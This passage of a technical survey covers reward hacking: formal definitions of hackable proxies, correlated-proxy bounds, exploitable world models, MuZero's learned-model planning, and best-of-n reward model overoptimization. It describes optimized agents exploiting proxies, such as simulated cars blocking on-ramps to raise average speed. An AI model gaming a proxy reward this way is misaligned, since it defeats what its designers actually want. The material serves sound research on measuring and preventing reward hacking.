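Visit counts depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward, so the true reward and the proxy put different weights on the same counts. Value is linear in the counts, so if one policy's counts lie halfway between those of two others, its value lies halfway between theirs under any reward.

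### The cleaning robot

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues call two rewards hackable over a set of policies if the set contains an inversion, which is a pair of policies that the two rewards rank in strictly opposite orders. Otherwise the rewards are unhackable. If two policies tie under one reward but not the other, they don't count as an inversion, so unhackability is a weaker condition than requiring both rewards to rank the policies identically.

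Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned, but the proxy gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms. The proxy is hackable over the eight combinations because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the true reward is 1 for the attic and 2 for the other two rooms together. If the robot must clean exactly one room, the proxy still favors the attic, but it no longer ranks a worse option above a better one because all three rooms have the same true reward.

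Rewarding the bedroom as well, (1, 1, 0), makes the proxy unhackable over all eight combinations. A combination with a higher proxy score includes at least one more rewarded room, which offsets the loss of the kitchen, so the true reward can't fall. But the robot may still skip the kitchen, because cleaning it adds nothing to the proxy score, and skipping it lowers the true reward by 1.

Ties can cause a larger loss than that. Suppose the true rewards are (1, 1.5, 3), the proxy is (1, 1, 1) and the robot must clean exactly one room. All three choices tie under the proxy, so there is no inversion, yet the robot may clean the attic instead of the kitchen and lose 2 in true reward.

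Unhackability guarantees only that switching to a policy with a higher proxy value never lowers the true value, which is not enough to make the proxy decision-sufficient.

### Policies that can be mixed

A proxy can rank every room correctly and still produce inversions when the robot may choose at random. Suppose the robot cleans one room a day, and the true rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are again (1, 1.5, 3), while the proxy rewards are (1, 2, 3). If the robot cleans the kitchen with probability k and the attic otherwise, it earns an average of 1 + 2k a day under both rewards. Always cleaning the bedroom earns 1.5 under the true reward and 2 under the proxy. At k = 0.4, the mixture earns 1.8, so it is better than always cleaning the bedroom, but the proxy ranks it lower. The same inversion occurs for every k between 0.25 and 0.5. Reducing the proxy's reward for the bedroom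 to 1.6 would narrow this range to between 0.25 and 0.3, but eliminating it would require reducing that reward to exactly 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. A reward is trivial on a set of policies if it gives them all the same value, in which case it cannot produce an inversion. A set contains an open set if it includes some policy together with all policies whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. The theorem is as follows:

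If a set of policies contains an open set, any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on it rank all its policies in the same order.

The proof is easiest when the policies include gambles, which toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow either the best policy or the worst one. Under each reward, any policy has the same value as some gamble. If that gamble differs between the two rewards, then a gamble halfway between the two is better than the policy under one reward and worse under the other, which is an inversion. Without inversions, the gamble must be the same under both rewards for every policy, so the rewards rank all policies alike.

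Ordinary policies cannot make that initial toss, so the full proof uses the geometry of visit counts. Policies that tie under a reward lie on a flat surface in the space of visit counts. If the surfaces of two rewards cross at a policy, there is a wedge between them where one reward is higher than at that policy and the other is lower. Any open set containing that policy also contains policies inside the wedge. The surfaces must therefore coincide to avoid an inversion, and because they are flat, agreement near one policy extends to all the others.

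The rewards can still differ in more than scale. For example, giving the robot an extra reward for entering a state and a suitable penalty for leaving it keeps the order of the policies.

The problem remains if we consider only policies close to the best, or only policies that almost always take the same action in a given state. Skalse and colleagues show that both sets contain open sets, so the theorem applies to them too.

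But the theorem does not imply that inversions are large. If the proxy differs from the true reward by at most c for every action, each policy's value is off by at most c/(1 − γ), because the visit counts add up to 1/(1 − γ). By the bound from value accuracy, an inversion can then lose at most 2c/(1 − γ) in true value. With c = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 2, while a policy that earns 1 at every step has a value of 100. Skalse and colleagues suggest that later work could ignore small inversions. Their advice that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized" does not follow for a designer who can accept a small loss.

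### Finite sets of policies

With finitely many policies, a designer has more proxies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues prove that any true reward then has a non-trivial proxy that ranks the policies differently but has no inversions. They find one by gradually changing the true reward into its negative, which reverses every ranking. A pair must tie before it reverses, so at the first tie the proxy ranks equally some pair that the true reward separates, but it has not yet reversed any pair.

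Suppose there are three policies, each of which always cleans one room, with true rewards of 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen. Lowering the bedroom's reward to 1 gives the proxy (1, 1, 3), which ties the attic and the bedroom, but maximizing it still selects the kitchen. Lowering the kitchen's reward to 1.5 instead gives (1, 1.5, 1.5). Both proxies are unhackable, but maximizing the second may select the bedroom, which has a true reward 1.5 lower than the kitchen's.

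The proof requires a path from the true reward to its negative that avoids trivial rewards. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* that such a path may not exist. If the visit counts of all the policies lie on one line, every difference in value is a multiple of the same number, so if one pair of policies ties, every pair does. With only two policies, for example, a non-trivial proxy either ranks them as the true reward does or reverses them. The theorem therefore needs at least three policies whose visit counts do not lie on a line, a condition most practical sets meet. The same exception disproves a corollary in the original paper, that a designer can always make some policies of different value tie without making the reward trivial. If there are only two policies, making them tie makes the reward trivial.

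Even in larger sets, designers cannot merge whichever policies they like. Skalse and colleagues examine an environment with two states, where one action leads to state 0 and the other to state 1. It has four deterministic policies, meaning policies that never choose at random: always go to 0, always go to 1, stay put, and switch every time. With a discount factor of 0.5 and an even chance of starting in either state, every reward satisfies

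J(always 0) + J(always 1) = 1.5 × J(stay) + 0.5 × J(switch).

Therefore, no reward can place both "always" policies above the other two. Only 12 of the 24 possible strict orders can occur. For each of these orders, a proxy can tie only two of the six pairs of policies, and only one at a time, without reversing another pair. Tying any three policies makes all four equal.

### Exact and partial maximizers

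Adding policies to a set can add inversions but not remove them, which fits the claim that a stronger search needs agreement over more options. But an exact maximizer, which always finds the policy with the highest proxy value, needs only top agreement. In the example with rewards (1, 1.5, 3) and (1, 2, 3), the rewards are hackable over all mixtures, but both rank always cleaning the kitchen first, so an exact maximizer has no regret. Training that stops early might move from the mixture with 40% kitchen to always cleaning the bedroom, which raises the proxy value from 1.8 to 2 and lowers the true value from 1.8 to 1.5.

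This contrast holds in general because a linear function reaches its highest value at a corner of the space of visit counts, and the corners are deterministic policies. Letting the program choose at random creates many new inversions, but it does not change the worst regret of an exact maximizer, whose proxy only has to identify the best deterministic policy. The strictness of the open-set theorem therefore matters mainly for searches that may stop partway.

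As in the five-option table, more freedom can also remove regret. A cleaning robot's true rewards for three rooms are 1, 1.5 and 3, while the proxy gives 1 for each. The robot may lose 2 in true reward if it has time for only one or two rooms, but it loses nothing when it has time to clean all three. The proxy is still hackable over all eight combinations of rooms, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (true reward 2.5) above the kitchen alone (true reward 3).

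A program can also become stronger by gaining new actions or reaching new states. This adds deterministic policies, and the proxy may overrate one of them enough to rank it first. A better optimizer and a larger set of possible actions therefore have different effects, although people may describe both as greater capability.

Skalse and colleagues consider whole orderings of policies because training may not find the best policy. Results vary from run to run, and an improvement in the training method can suddenly change what a program does. They concede that their definition is "arguably too strict" and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, since an inversion may involve a policy that training would never encounter. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes will not solve climate change along the way. They worry more about simple policies with low proxy value and high true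 value, because training can pass through them early. The designer then sees good results, trusts the proxy and keeps training until the true value falls.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reject unhackability as too restrictive and start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. They require only that the proxy and the true reward correlate over the states and actions that the base policy visits. They call such a proxy hackable if a policy that maximizes it has a lower true value than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and proves that its method produces a proxy that is not hackable. The policy selected with such a proxy can still have large regret, because the definition compares it with the base policy instead of the best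 one.

In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, a few self-driving cars help to regulate highway traffic. The true reward is based on total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated among human drivers. Cars trained on speed alone blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound on how far such a breakdown can go. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the base policy's visits, and let r be their correlation. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus a remainder with standard deviation √(1 − r²). Let D be the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' visits, which is the average, over the base policy's visits, of the squared relative change in how often each state and action occurs. Switching to the new policy can raise the average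 of the remainder by at most √((1 − r²)D). If the average proxy reward rises by P, then

gain in true reward ≥ [P − √((1 − r²)D)] / r.

With r = 0.6, P = 1 and D = 1.21, the true reward rises by at least 0.2 standard deviations. If D is 1.69 instead, the bound is negative and guarantees no improvement.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, find the worst true reward that fits the correlation. Their bound is

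gain in true reward ≥ rP − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²),

which raises the guarantee in the example from 0.20 to 0.23. Both bounds are positive under exactly the same condition, when P exceeds √((1 − r²)D), so the newer one does not certify any additional policies as improvements. It does change which policy looks best. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, policies trained on their bound had better worst-case rewards than policies trained by Laidlaw and colleagues' method. That is partly what one would expect, since training aimed at the worst case.

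Neither bound applies if the new policy does things the base policy never does. The correlation then places no limit on the true reward, which Liu and colleagues note can be arbitrarily bad.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √D. Penalizing changes in action probabilities instead can fail when small changes add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step drove glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The table shows the true reward in four simulated tasks, where higher is better.

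| Task | Base policy | Trained on proxy alone | Proxy with penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, in thousands | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control, in thousands | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every case, training on the proxy alone produced a policy worse than the base policy, and adding the penalty produced one that was better. In traffic and glucose control, the penalized policy achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task it achieved only 11%, so staying close to the base policy can avoid disaster but still miss most of the possible improvement. These are best-case results, because the researchers report the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a designer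 without access to the true reward could not choose it that way.

### How much information a capable optimizer needs

Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is good, the rest are bad, and the quality of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Each outcome belongs to one of L equally likely menus, and an optimizer can bring about only the outcomes on the menu that comes up. The designer must fix the proxy before knowing which menu that will be. The optimizer then brings about the outcome on the menu with the highest proxy score.

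If q is the share of good outcomes, choosing a good one from a given menu with probability V requires at least

V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))

bits of information about the true reward. With q = 0.001 and V = 0.9 this is 8.5 bits, a little less than the ten bits needed to name one item out of 1,000. Each menu contains different outcomes, so information about one does not help with another. The proxy must therefore contain at least 8.5 × L bits, or 8,500 bits for 1,000 menus and 8.5 million for a million. In a more general version of this bound, L becomes one divided by the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome.

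A weaker optimizer may need far less information. If it can only choose among ordinary ways of acting, and 90% of those turn out well, then q is 0.9 and the bound is zero, because picking at random already gives a good outcome 90% of the time. A proxy with a small fraction of a bit of information can improve on random choice if the ordinary policies differ in true value and the optimizer favors higher scores only slightly. If the same optimizer had to search among all outcomes, it could do worse than one that ignored the proxy.

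This is a reason to match the strength of the optimizer to the information in its proxy, but the numbers depend heavily on the assumption that outcomes are unrelated. In practice, one rule can determine the quality of many outcomes. If outcomes fall into groups that are good or bad together, and each group has an even chance of being within the optimizer's reach, the bound in the example falls to 17 bits. The bound also assumes that nobody can revise the proxy. A designer who can correct it after seeing the menu needs information only about that menu. Because the bound is a minimum, a proxy that meets it can still be unsafe.

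### World models that rank policies wrongly

A program can also misjudge policies because it wrongly predicts where actions lead, even if its reward is correct. A world model gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call a world model exploitable over a set of policies if some two policies in the set have opposite orders in the model and the real environment under the same reward.

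The geometric proof for rewards does not extend to world models. Changing a model's predictions changes each policy's visit counts, which changing the reward does not, so a policy's value under the model and its real value are no longer linear functions on the same space. Bhamidipaty and colleagues consider how each value changes as one adjusts a policy's action probabilities. If at some policy the two values do not rise most steeply in the same direction, some small adjustment raises one and lowers the other. Making that adjustment and its reverse gives two policies whose order under the model is the reverse of their real order. If the two values rise most steeply in the same direction everywhere, one can move between any two policies that tie under the model without changing the real value, so they tie in reality too, and the two orders are identical.

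On any set of policies that contains an open set, a world model is therefore exploitable unless the model or the environment gives every policy the same value, or the two rank all policies in the same order. The argument uses nothing specific to world models, so it also proves the theorem about rewards.

For any finite set of policies whose visit counts do not lie on a line, there is a safe reward that orders the policies differently from the true reward. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found no such guarantee for world models. Their counterexample has two states, each with a rewarded action. One policy always takes the rewarded action, another never does, and a third takes it in only one of the states. Every world model ranks the policy that always takes the rewarded action first and the one that never does last, so no safe world model can order the three differently from the true one.

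This failure is harmless, since even a very inaccurate model would choose correctly there. No simple condition is known that identifies the safe models for a given finite set, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues doubt that one exists.

They do give a guarantee against large inversions. A model is ε-exploitable if it ranks some pair wrongly and the gap between the two policies exceeds ε both in the model and in reality. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the model's predictions, measured as the greatest difference in the probability it gives to any set of next states. The effective horizon, h = 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many steps ahead matter. The model is not ε-exploitable on any set of policies if h is at most

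H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the safe horizon H is 11 steps. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that every longer horizon is unsafe for some model with that error. Suppose a program earns 1 at each step until it falls into a trap, where it earns nothing forever. The safe action never leads to the trap and the risky action leads to it 1% of the time, but the model swaps the two. With h = 11, always taking the safe action is worth 11 and always taking the risky one is worth 10, and the model reverses these values. At any longer horizon, the gap between the two values exceeds 1.

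The gap grows roughly with the square of the horizon, because a longer horizon gives more chances to fall into the trap and more reward to lose afterward. Cutting δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore extends the safe horizon only from 11 steps to 101. These figures assume a fixed tolerance of 1, even though the total reward at stake grows with the horizon. If the program may lose a tenth of the highest possible value, the same cut in δ extends the safe horizon from about 12 steps to about 1,100.

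A model within its safe horizon can still produce a regret larger than ε, because the definition ignores any pair of policies whose values differ only slightly under the model, however large the real difference is. The proof bounds the model's error in each policy's value by ε, so choosing the policy with the highest value under the model loses at most 2ε.

The guarantee covers every set of policies, so it is stricter than a particular search requires. It depends on the model's largest error anywhere, so one badly predicted action can shorten the safe horizon to a few steps, even if no policy worth considering would take that action.

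## MuZero: planning inside a learned model

A world model that is wrong about many actions can still support good choices if the search stays with actions the model predicts well. DeepMind's program MuZero plans this way, using a model it learns from its own play. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) report in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that MuZero matched the earlier program AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, although AlphaZero plans with the actual rules. It also set a record for average performance across 57 Atari games.

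### How MuZero chooses a move

MuZero's model has three trained functions. The first turns what the program observes, such as a board or the latest screen images, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and predicts its value, meaning the total future reward, and a set of action probabilities called the policy prior.

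Training runs the model five steps along the actions that were played. It adjusts all three functions together so that predicted rewards match the rewards received, predicted values match later results, and the prior matches the search's choices. Training does not require a hidden state to contain enough information to reconstruct the board or the screen.

To choose a move, MuZero builds a tree of possible futures inside the model. Each simulation starts from the present hidden state, follows actions already in the tree and adds one new hidden state at the end. The new state's predicted value, plus any rewards predicted on the way, then updates the average value of each action that led there. At every step, the simulation takes the action with the highest

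Q + c × P × √n / (1 + k),

where Q is the action's average value so far, P is its prior probability, k is the number of times it has been tried from that state, n is the total number of tries for all actions there, and c is a factor that starts at about 1.25 and grows slowly. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, then favors the moves that the simulations tried most often.

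Here the options are sequences of actions, the surrogate is their predicted value, and the reachable set contains the sequences the simulations try. The prior largely determines this set. Suppose there are two moves. The first has an average value of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an untried move counts as 0. If the prior gives the second move a probability of 1%, the search first tries it after about 1,600 simulations, twice as many as MuZero runs for a move in Go. If the prior gave both moves equal probability, the search would try the second after two simulations.

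### Value equivalence

MuZero's model does not have to predict everything about a game, but it does have to predict what planning uses. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define this requirement for a stated set of policies and a stated set of functions. Each function v gives every state a number, such as an estimate of its future reward. For a given policy, the Bellman update replaces a state's number with the average of

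reward + γ × v(next state),

where γ is the discount factor. Two models are value equivalent if they produce the same update in every state, for every policy and every function in the two sets.

Suppose a machine is either working or broken each morning, and its owner can run it or service it. The rewards are known, so a model consists of four probabilities that the machine will be working the next morning, one for each combination of state and action. If the machine is working now, the true probabilities are 0.7 after running it and 0.9 after servicing it. If it is broken, they are 0.1 and 0.5. The set of functions contains only one, which gives 1 to a working machine and 0 to a broken one.

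| Policies in the set | What the model must get right | Probabilities left free |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 4 |
| Toss a coin each day | The average over both actions in each state (0.8 and 0.3) | 2 |
| Toss a coin each day; always run | All four probabilities | 0 |

If the set contains only the coin-tossing policy, a model can swap 0.7 and 0.9 and still predict that policy's results perfectly. But this model wrongly predicts that a working machine is more likely to keep working if it is run than if it is serviced. Adding the policy that always runs the machine to the set leaves only the true model.

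Adding functions to the set can also exclude models, but not every addition does. A function that gives both states the same number excludes nothing, because every model predicts its average correctly. Grimm and colleagues prove that the same is true of any function that is a weighted sum of functions already in the set. A similar rule holds for policies. With as many independent functions as states, and as many independent policies as actions, only the true model is left.

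To let a model ignore irrelevant details, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires only that it give each policy in a given set its correct long-run value. Many models can meet this requirement even if the set contains every policy. For example, if a machine has a light that flickers without affecting anything, a model can predict the light wrongly and still pass.

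If a model gives the correct value to every deterministic policy, the best policy in the model is provably also the best in reality. Without further information, we can't safely exempt any policy from this requirement, because the model could then give that policy any value, and the exempted policy might be the best one. The requirement is still stricter than necessary for choosing the best policy, since a model that doubles every reward changes the values but not which policy is best.

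Grimm and colleagues also show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training reduces an upper bound on this kind of error. They used this finding to modify MuZero, which slightly improved its Atari results. But the training data come from MuZero's own past play, so the model can have a low training error and still be wrong about policies MuZero has never followed.

### Errors on unfamiliar policies

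*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how far the learned model's accuracy extends. The researchers trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They ran the same sequences of actions in the learned model and the true one, and compared the total rewards.

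The error for the policy that had gathered the data was close to zero over short sequences but grew steadily up to the longest sequences tested, which were 10 steps in the first two environments and 5 in Breakout. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the agents' own policies.

He and colleagues next tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two environments. The less likely an agent was to take a sequence, the larger the model's error. They also used models saved at one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate about the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later policies. The pattern was weaker in Breakout, possibly because different policies earn similar rewards over only five steps.

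These errors matter for planning because the later policies are usually better. If the model undervalues a better policy, searching deeper in the same model won't lead to it.

### Search with and without the learned prior

The central experiment compared search guided by the learned prior with search under a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability. He et al. ran both kinds of search in the learned model and in the true one. They replaced MuZero's value predictions at the end of each simulation with random play inside the model, so that the results would depend mainly on the model.

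| Environment | Learned model, uniform prior | Learned model, learned prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Worked to some degree, but far worse than with the true model | Beat the prior alone, but by much less than with the true model |
| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Beat the prior alone, but by much less than with the true model |
| Breakout | Failed completely | Improved with more simulations, but never beat the prior alone |

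As the number of simulations grew, the learned prior's advantage faded in the true model but persisted in the learned model. It would have faded in both if the prior only saved time. Switching to a uniform prior also did more damage in the learned model than in the true one, except in Breakout.

He and colleagues attribute this to where the prior steers the search. The prior imitates the agent's own behavior, and the model is most accurate about that behavior. They tested this explanation in Cart Pole after 2,000 of the 100,000 training steps. With the learned prior, the search stayed closer to the actions the prior favored, and the model's value errors along the simulated sequences were smaller than with the uniform prior. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it comes from one simple environment early in training.

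Breakout also shows that an agent's success in play is weak evidence about its model. The complete agents, which used their value predictions, beat the prior alone in all three environments, but in Breakout much of that advantage may have come from the value predictions. But random play is a crude replacement for those predictions, so the experiment may understate how much the model contributes.

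### Protection and its price

One can read these results as evidence that limiting the search's reach helps. The model is not decision-sufficient over all action sequences, but the prior mostly confines the search to sequences that the model evaluates fairly accurately. This reduces regret but can increase the value missed, the other part of the shortfall, because the prior also keeps the search away from unfamiliar sequences that might be better.

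He et al. favor the second reading. They speculate that MuZero succeeds less because it plans well than because the model gives it a richer way to represent values and policies.

The two readings are compatible because the limit applies to one search at a time. A search that improves slightly on the prior provides a better target for training the prior. The improved policy then generates new data, and training on that data makes the model more accurate about the actions this policy takes. A series of small improvements can therefore lead to a policy that the first model would have evaluated incorrectly.

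Schrittwieser and colleagues' experiments on the Atari game Ms. Pacman fit this account. Agents that used more simulations per move during training improved faster. An otherwise similar agent trained without search learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Across the Atari games, fully trained agents played well even with a single simulation, which means they were following the prior alone. By then, training had probably built most of the search's benefit into the prior.

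### Longer searches after training

Once training ends, the model stays the same however long the search runs. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with searches of about 0.1 seconds and tested it with searches of up to 10 seconds. Its performance matched AlphaZero's across that range. In Atari, performance rose only slightly with more simulations, leveled off at around 100 and then fell a little.

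In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) found a similar division across five games, using a separate agent for each. More simulations improved play in Go and in Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row. They made no difference in Pong, which the agent had already mastered. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. Guei and colleagues also trained a network to turn hidden states back into images, and found that the models followed the board games more accurately than the Atari games.

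MuZero checks whether moves are legal only at the current position, so a longer search reaches positions that cannot occur in the game. In Gomoku, larger search trees contained more positions past the end of the game. These did little harm, because the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end.

Guei and colleagues attribute MuZero's robustness to averaging. In Go, the values it predicted for deeper positions were individually less accurate, but some were too high and others too low, so their average was closer to the truth. They argue that the search still finds the best move if each move's average error shrinks toward zero. This assumption is strong because the search returns most often to moves that look good, including overrated ones.

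These results narrow He and colleagues' conclusion. A learned model can support much longer searches than those used in training, at least in board games when the search still uses the learned prior.

### Repairing the model and the values

Some later work repairs the training itself. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) shows that losses like MuZero's can be lower for a wrong model than for the correct one when the model makes random predictions. Suppose the owner runs the working machine from the earlier example, which has a 0.7 chance of working the next day. Training draws a next state from the model and penalizes the squared difference between its value, 1 or 0, and the value of the state that actually follows. The two values differ 42% of the time with a model that has the correct probability, but only 30%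 of the time with a model in which the machine always works, so training favors the second model. Training also favors a model in which a serviced machine always works, so running and servicing look equally safe.

Voelcker and colleagues correct this by drawing several predictions from the model and subtracting their estimated variance from the loss. They recommend learning the values separately, with a standard loss. The original MuZero avoids the problem because its model is deterministic and can represent the uncertain outcome as a single hidden state with a value of 0.7.

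Another problem arises when the search chooses different actions from the policy whose values the system is learning. TD-MPC2, a system for controlling simulated robots, searches a few steps ahead, then adds an estimate of the reward from following its learned policy after that. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, found that these estimates were 15% too high in a simple hopping task, 231% too high for a trotting dog, and 2,159% too high for a running humanoid. The search usually chose better actions than the learned policy, so the data contained too few examples of that policy's actions to correct the overestimates.

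Their fix keeps the learned policy close to the actions that past searches chose but does not restrict the search. They argue that restricting the search would reduce exploration. The change greatly improved performance on the humanoid tasks.

A wide search during training can also correct values that are too low. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested TD-MPC2's value estimates on a much stronger policy for making a simulated dog run. A version trained without search badly underestimated that policy and predicted almost the same value for every episode. Training with a search that sampled many random action sequences made the errors much smaller. This supports He and colleagues' point that a model may undervalue policies better than those in its data.

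*Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) directs this exploration by tracking the model's uncertainty about each part of the tree, so the search can select unfamiliar actions to gather data about them. It solved versions of a difficult exploration problem that ordinary AlphaZero and MuZero were practically unable to solve. *VPFlow* (2026) learns from a fixed dataset and cannot explore, so it combines a model based on value equivalence with a penalty that keeps the policy close to the data.

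### When the search does more than the final choice

A wider search can also improve results when the surrogate is poor at picking among the final candidates. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, studied planners that score a sequence of actions by how close its predicted result is to an image of the goal. These planners are not value equivalent. In each round, they sample sequences, then sample new ones around those with the best scores.

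In a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, Zhang and Li increased the search from 320 sequences to 9,000, and success with a single plan rose from 12.5% to 67.4%. After the small search, the best-scored sequence in the final round succeeded 18.1% of the time, compared with 1.8% for a random one. After the large search, both succeeded 66.7% of the time. The score had already guided the search toward good sequences, but it no longer helped to choose among those that remained.

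A better model does not always help such planners. *IMWM* (2026) replaced a learned model with the true one but kept the search the same size. Performance barely improved, and it fell on one task, because the search often proposed no sequence that would work. Zhang and Li trained two new scorers that ranked fixed sets of sequences better than the original score, but neither raised the success rate when the planner used it to search.

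## Choosing among language model outputs with a learned scorer

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Best-of-n selection samples n answers and returns the one with the highest score. The score usually comes from a reward model, a network trained on pairs of answers to predict which one a reader prefers. The reward model is the surrogate, the n answers are the reachable set, and n is the search width.

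A reward model that ranks every pair of answers to a prompt correctly always selects the best of the answers sampled. But *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that such a model can be worse than a less accurate one for training a language model by reinforcement learning. Training depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, so a perfect ranking with nearly equal scores may provide only a weak training signal.

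### Gold scores that rise and then fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as selection gets stronger. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for true value. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of those labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized answers for a smaller model's score and checked the gold score of those answers.

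They measured the amount of optimization by how far it moves the distribution of answers from the original one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes each answer the optimized system returns, asks how many times likelier that answer has become, and averages the natural logarithm of this factor. For best-of-n without ties it is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

To see why, let u be the share of all possible answers that a given answer outscores. Best-of-n multiplies that answer's probability by n × u^(n − 1), because the other n − 1 draws must all score lower. The average of ln u over the selected answers is −1/n, which gives the formula.

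The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence. It grows slowly, from 2.4 at n = 1,000 to 3.2 at n = 60,000. If the original model's gold score is set to 0, the fitted curves are

- best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

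The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The gold score declines slowly as n increases past the peak. If the peak is at d = 2, or about 150 answers, the score returns to its starting point only at about 24 million answers, far beyond the range tested.

Larger reward models had a smaller β and reached higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 training pairs, reward models of every size barely beat chance. A larger language model started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. Reinforcement learning moved much farther from the starting model than best-of-n for the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods.

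The main limitation is that the gold model is itself a reward model, so the experiments don't measure any loss caused by differences between its scores and what people want.

Later work found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as the true value. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this pattern inevitable for a broad class of selection methods that includes best-of-n. That cannot hold for every reward model, since one that equals the true value plus a constant always selects correctly.

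Yano and colleagues describe four possible shapes for answers that are either right or wrong: a steady rise, a steady fall, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise. Suppose a share p of answers is right, and the reward model scores the right answer higher in a share q of pairs with one right and one wrong answer. Going from one draw to two then raises the chance of selecting a right answer by

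p(1 − p)(2q − 1).

With p = 0.2 and q = 0.7, the chance rises from 20% to 26.4%. Accuracy on random pairs therefore determines whether the second draw helps. For large n, the outcome depends instead on which group has the highest scores, as it does with light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors.

Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers usually varied more, a combination that makes accuracy rise and then fall. Accuracy fell in some settings and leveled off or rose slowly in others.

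### Five outputs and three ways to optimize

A developer can raise a system's score by training its weights, selecting among its answers or rewriting its prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares these methods in an example with five possible outputs and two surrogates.

| Output | Share of answers | True value | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
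| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Both surrogates have a largest error of 0.9. Surrogate A makes this error on output 5, which the system gives once in 200 answers, and it ranks the three most common outputs correctly. Surrogate B makes it on output 1, which accounts for half of all answers, and ranks all the outputs correctly except that one.

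In best-of-n, the probability that the selected output scores at or below a given level is the share of the model's outputs that do, raised to the power n. This formula can be used to calculate the selected output's expected true value exactly.

| Answers drawn | Selected by A | Selected by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

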